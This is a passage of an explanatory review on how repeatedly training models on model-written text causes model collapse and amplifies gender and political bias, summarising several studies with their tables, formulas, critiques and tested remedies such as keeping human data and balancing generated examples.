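Repeated training on model-written text can also cause model collapse, in which rare content gradually disappears and the model's output drifts from the original data. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 texts, and a model that reproduces this rate perfectly writes 1,000 texts for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). In that case, the successor has no examples of the phrase to learn from, and the phrase is unlikely to return unless it appears in new human text.

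Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, tested the effect of training on earlier models' text. They used logical expressions because a program can check whether each one is correct. The models kept producing correct expressions, but the expressions became less varied, especially when a larger share of the data was model-written. Fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

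Collapse can harm minorities even when no model exaggerates anything, because chance alone can remove rare content and minorities are by definition rarer in the data. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each on its predecessor's images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated images.

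Which group comes to dominate can depend on incidental details. Wyllie and colleagues trained a chain of models on coloured digits, which they had divided into two classes. The generated images drifted towards a shape like an 8, so the class containing 8 came to dominate. On FairFace, another set of faces, the images deteriorated badly but the groups stayed balanced. None of these were language models, so the results show what a loop can do to a minority, but not how fast it would happen in text.

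Wyllie and colleagues also found that the damage can go unnoticed. They trained a chain of classifiers in which each model supplied the labels for the next. A classifier seemed almost perfectly accurate and fair when they judged it by its predecessor's labels, but both accuracy and fairness had fallen when they compared it with the original data.

### Five rounds of machine-written biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a language model in rounds on text from earlier models and measured gender bias after every round. They argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and call this fairness collapse.

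Their model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model with half a billion parameters. They first trained it on 27,752 of De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. Five rounds of training on the model's own biographies followed. It wrote these in two ways:

- For seeded text, the researchers kept the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a human biography, and the model wrote the rest. About 52% of the result was machine-written.
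- For few-shot text, the model wrote a whole biography from a prompt that named the profession and included three human examples.

They also varied the training. In the continued version, each round started from the model the previous round produced. In the restarted version, the latest model still wrote the new text, but training began again from an earlier copy.

To measure bias, they gave the model human biographies that it had not trained on. It had to choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as attorney and paralegal. The overall gap combines the differences in true-positive rates between men and women across the professions $c$:

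$$\text{Gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\big(\mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{men}} - \mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}\big)^2}$$

The table gives this gap in percentage points. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human biographies. The control, in the paper's appendix, kept training on the same biographies for four more rounds.

| Round | Human text only | Seeded, continued | Few-shot, continued | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted |
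|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 12.57 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 11.31 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 12.44 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 12.57 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
| 5 | – | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |

The control is the strongest evidence. All 20 results with machine-written text are above 13.18, and all four further results with human text are below it. Repeated training on biographies therefore didn't widen the gap by itself, so the machine-written text very probably caused the increase.

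There is less evidence that the bias keeps compounding. With restarts, most of the increase came in the first round. The gap for seeded text was 17.51 after one round and 17.92 after five, which looks more like the levelling off in the recurrence than steady growth. In the continued version with seeded text, the gap hardly changed between the first and third rounds, then rose by 4.5 points in the fourth.

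With few-shot text and continued training, the gap rose to 18.82 and then fell to 13.45. The fall probably reflects a weaker model rather than a fairer one. Between the second and fifth rounds, the model's accuracy at choosing professions dropped from 78.9% to 71.7%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ended at 24.6%, about what guessing would give.

### Did the bias come first?

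Proskurina and colleagues base their claim about timing partly on perplexity. In the continued version with seeded text, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 while the gap widened. But they measured it on each round's own training text, much of which the model had generated. That text may have become more predictable from round to round, so the improvement is weak evidence about the model's command of human language. The control's perplexity also fell, to 12.01, as it trained repeatedly on the same biographies. Perplexity on human biographies outside the training data would have been a better test.

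The MMLU score is more informative. It fell from 42.1% to 33.8% after four rounds of continued training on seeded text, but the control trained on human text fell almost as far, to 34.6%. Most of the loss therefore came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, regardless of who wrote them. This partly supports the researchers' argument, because the seeded text widened the gap but reduced the model's general knowledge only slightly more than human text did.

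The gap was less useful as an early warning, though, because its largest rise with seeded text and continued training came in the fourth round, after the MMLU score had already dropped by 6.6 points.

The results by profession show what the wider gap meant in practice. In the same version, two professions account for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared gaps:

- For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points. The alternative answer was "paralegal", so the model increasingly took female attorneys for paralegals.
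- For nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points. The alternative was "physician", so the model increasingly took male nurses for physicians.

Both changes follow familiar stereotypes, but others look more like noise. For fashion models, for example, the gap went from 21.4 points in favour of women in the fourth round to 23.6 points in favour of men in the fifth.

Other measures of bias gave mixed results. On SoFA, which compares how probable a model finds stereotypes about different groups, the bias score doubled from 0.509 to 1.020 with seeded text and continued training. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of stereotyped choices fell from 57.8% before the loop to 55.6%, slightly closer to the ideal of 50%. A third measure, the gap in how well the model predicts men's and women's biographies, changed nearly as much in the control, so machine-written text can't explain most of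 that change.

Proskurina and colleagues report one result per version and round, and don't show how much results vary between runs. They are inconsistent about whether the restarts began from the original Qwen model or from the one trained on human biographies. If they began from the one trained on biographies, both versions with seeded text had the same training in the first round, and the 1.7-point difference between them gives an idea of how much chance contributes. The study covers one small model and one kind of bias, in English, and the researchers warn that much larger models may behave differently.

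### Political slant over ten rounds

Political bias grew in an earlier experiment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a new version of every article, and the next model was trained on those versions. This process ran for ten rounds, and a separate classifier judged each article's political slant.

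Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised this share to 53.7%, and training on model-written articles raised it further, to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth round, after which it levelled off. The share of centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so the additional right-leaning articles almost entirely replaced left-leaning ones.

A balanced dataset therefore did not produce a balanced model, perhaps because GPT-2 already favoured some ways of writing about politics. Generating the text deterministically, without random sampling, may also have contributed.

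The slant is hard to measure in degraded text. By the tenth round, many articles were repetitive and incoherent, and a classifier trained on real journalism may misjudge them. Perplexity still kept improving, because repetition is easy to predict. Proskurina and colleagues' evidence on timing has the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues also argue that growing bias and collapsing quality have separate causes inside the model. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed along with the slant, 1,033 had weights that changed along with text quality, and 389 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance ($3243 \times 1033 / 9216$). The overlap therefore gives no sign of a common mechanism, but it is also no smaller than chance would produce.

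### When the bias settles or moves the other way

The recurrence assumes that a model only exaggerates its data. A model may also have a preference of its own, which pulls its text towards a particular level. If $z_t$ is the log-odds of "he" in round $t$, a simple version is

$$z_{t+1} = b\,z_t + c$$

where $c$ reflects the model's preference and $b$ is how much of the previous skew it keeps. With $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, the share of "he" settles at 60% from any starting point. From 70% it falls to 65%, 63% and 61%, and from 50% it rises to 55%, 57% and 59%.

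Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) report such a pattern in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*. They started with 50 instructions, such as one to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and had Google's Gemma 2 2B write five new ones from each. They then ran two more rounds, the last of which produced 6,250 instructions. They repeated this with three sets of starting instructions. To measure bias, they calculated the share of instructions whose vector was clearly closer to typically male or typically female jobs, and the share of gendered instructions that paired a pronoun with a job in a stereotyped way.

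| Starting set | Vectors, at the start | Vectors, after three rounds | Pairings, at the start | Pairings, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bias | 8.0% | 10.9% | 20.0% | 34.2% |
| Medium bias | 18.0% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| High bias | 27.3% | 20.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% |

By the first measure, bias rose in the low-bias set and fell in the high-bias set. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the text moves towards a model-specific bias level of 11% to 13%. However, the high-bias set was still well above that level after three rounds, and stereotyped pairings increased or stayed about the same. Gemma rewrote its own text but was never retrained on it, so its preferences could not change. A chain of newly trained models could still compound the bias.

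*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance* retrained models and found that the results differed between them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human biographies mixed with text that Llama had written. In most versions of the data, they had prompted Llama to include a particular form of bias. Whether this text made up 5% or 50% of the data, accuracy at recognising professions rose for men's biographies and fell for women's. Fine-tuning also raised the salaries the models recommended for both men and women, but more for men.

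In a further test, Llama wrote biographies without any instruction about gender, and these made up half of the data in each round. Although the other half was human-written, the bias grew over several rounds, with recommended salaries rising for men and falling for women. Accuracy eventually declined for everyone. Llama had written more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, so someone counting the texts would have wrongly expected women to benefit.

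GPT-4o-mini moved in the opposite direction. After fine-tuning on 89,600 biographies, half of them machine-written, it recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and chose men less often for jobs. The researchers suggest that preference training had already made the model favour underrepresented groups, and that its own text strengthened this tendency. They did not test this explanation, but it fits other studies in which chatbots overcorrected. If it is right, training on model-written text may strengthen a developer's correction as well as a stereotype from pretraining.

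### Keeping human text in the data

Wang and colleagues tested two remedies that keep human-written articles in the training data. In one, they added a random 10% of the human articles to each round's training data. In the other, they kept all the earlier data, both human and machine-written, and added the new text to it. After ten rounds, 41.9% of the articles leaned right with the first method and 42.7% with the second, both less than before the loop began. Both methods also largely prevented the text from deteriorating.

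In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues started from only centrist articles and again kept 10% of them in each round. The generated text stayed coherent, but its share of centrist articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues describe this as bias amplification that the method could not prevent. However, all of the human articles were centrist, so the model was moving towards its human data. Keeping human text limits how far a model drifts from that text, but it can't correct a skew that the text already has.

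Wyllie and colleagues found that an equal mix of real and generated images greatly slowed the damage in their chains. In the seeded biographies, however, the gap between men and women still widened, even though nearly half of the text was human-written. The human part was always the opening, while the model supplied the later career details, which may matter more for telling an attorney from a paralegal.

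Taori and Hashimoto also tried to keep a model close to its training data by deliberately overfitting it. A model that has nearly memorised its data tends to reproduce the original proportions, and in their experiments overfitting made toxicity and repetition much more stable. When Wang and colleagues tried it, the political slant grew more slowly at first but not in later rounds, and the text became even worse.

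### Filtering and balancing generated text

If developers can't get enough human text, they can try to improve the text that models write. Kattamuri and colleagues compared filtering with balancing. Filtering removed instructions that scored high for stereotyped wording. Balancing added gender-swapped versions, such as "male nurse" and "female engineer". They then trained a simple classifier to predict gender associations from the instructions and measured the average gap between its probabilities for "male" and "female".

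| Method | Low starting bias | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Filtering | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Gender-swapped versions | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |

Balancing reduced the average by 91%. Filtering helped in one case but nearly doubled the score in another. Adding neutral instructions instead of swapped ones didn't help, so the improvement did not come from more data.

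There is reason to doubt this measure. Without any correction, the score was highest for the least biased starting set and lowest for the most biased one, the reverse of what one would expect. Balanced data also push such a classifier towards equal probabilities almost automatically. A more convincing test would fine-tune a language model on the balanced text and compare how it treats men and women on a task.

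Wyllie and colleagues tested balancing the data as models learn from earlier models' output. Their method, STAR, generates more examples than it needs, uses classifiers to identify each example's group and label, and balances these as evenly as it can in every training batch. This significantly reduced unfairness in three of their four chains of classifiers. It did not help on FairFace, because the generator produced too few usable faces from most racial groups. Balancing therefore has to begin while the model still generates usable examples from minority groups.

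Balancing can also cause harm. If a batch contains few examples from a minority, the method may select them repeatedly, which gives any errors in their labels more influence on the next model. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that giving some political views extra weight could distort the sample and hasten model collapse.

The bias inheritance researchers tried three other remedies in single rounds of fine-tuning. A warning in front of machine-written text worked best for gender bias and classification. Masking words that identify a group helped mainly when only 5% of the data was machine-written, probably because subtler cues matter more at higher shares. The third method added a penalty to the loss when the average representation $\phi$ of the human data $P_o$ differed from that of the machine-written data $P_a$:

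$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \big(\mathbb{E}_{P_o}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_a}[\phi(x,y)]\big)^2$$

This worked better for classification and salary recommendations than for hiring, and better when machine-written text made up 5% or 10% of the data. Like keeping human text, it is limited by treating the human data as the standard. It also compares only averages, so if half of the machine-written biographies exaggerate a stereotype and the other half reverse it, their average could match the human data and the penalty would be zero.
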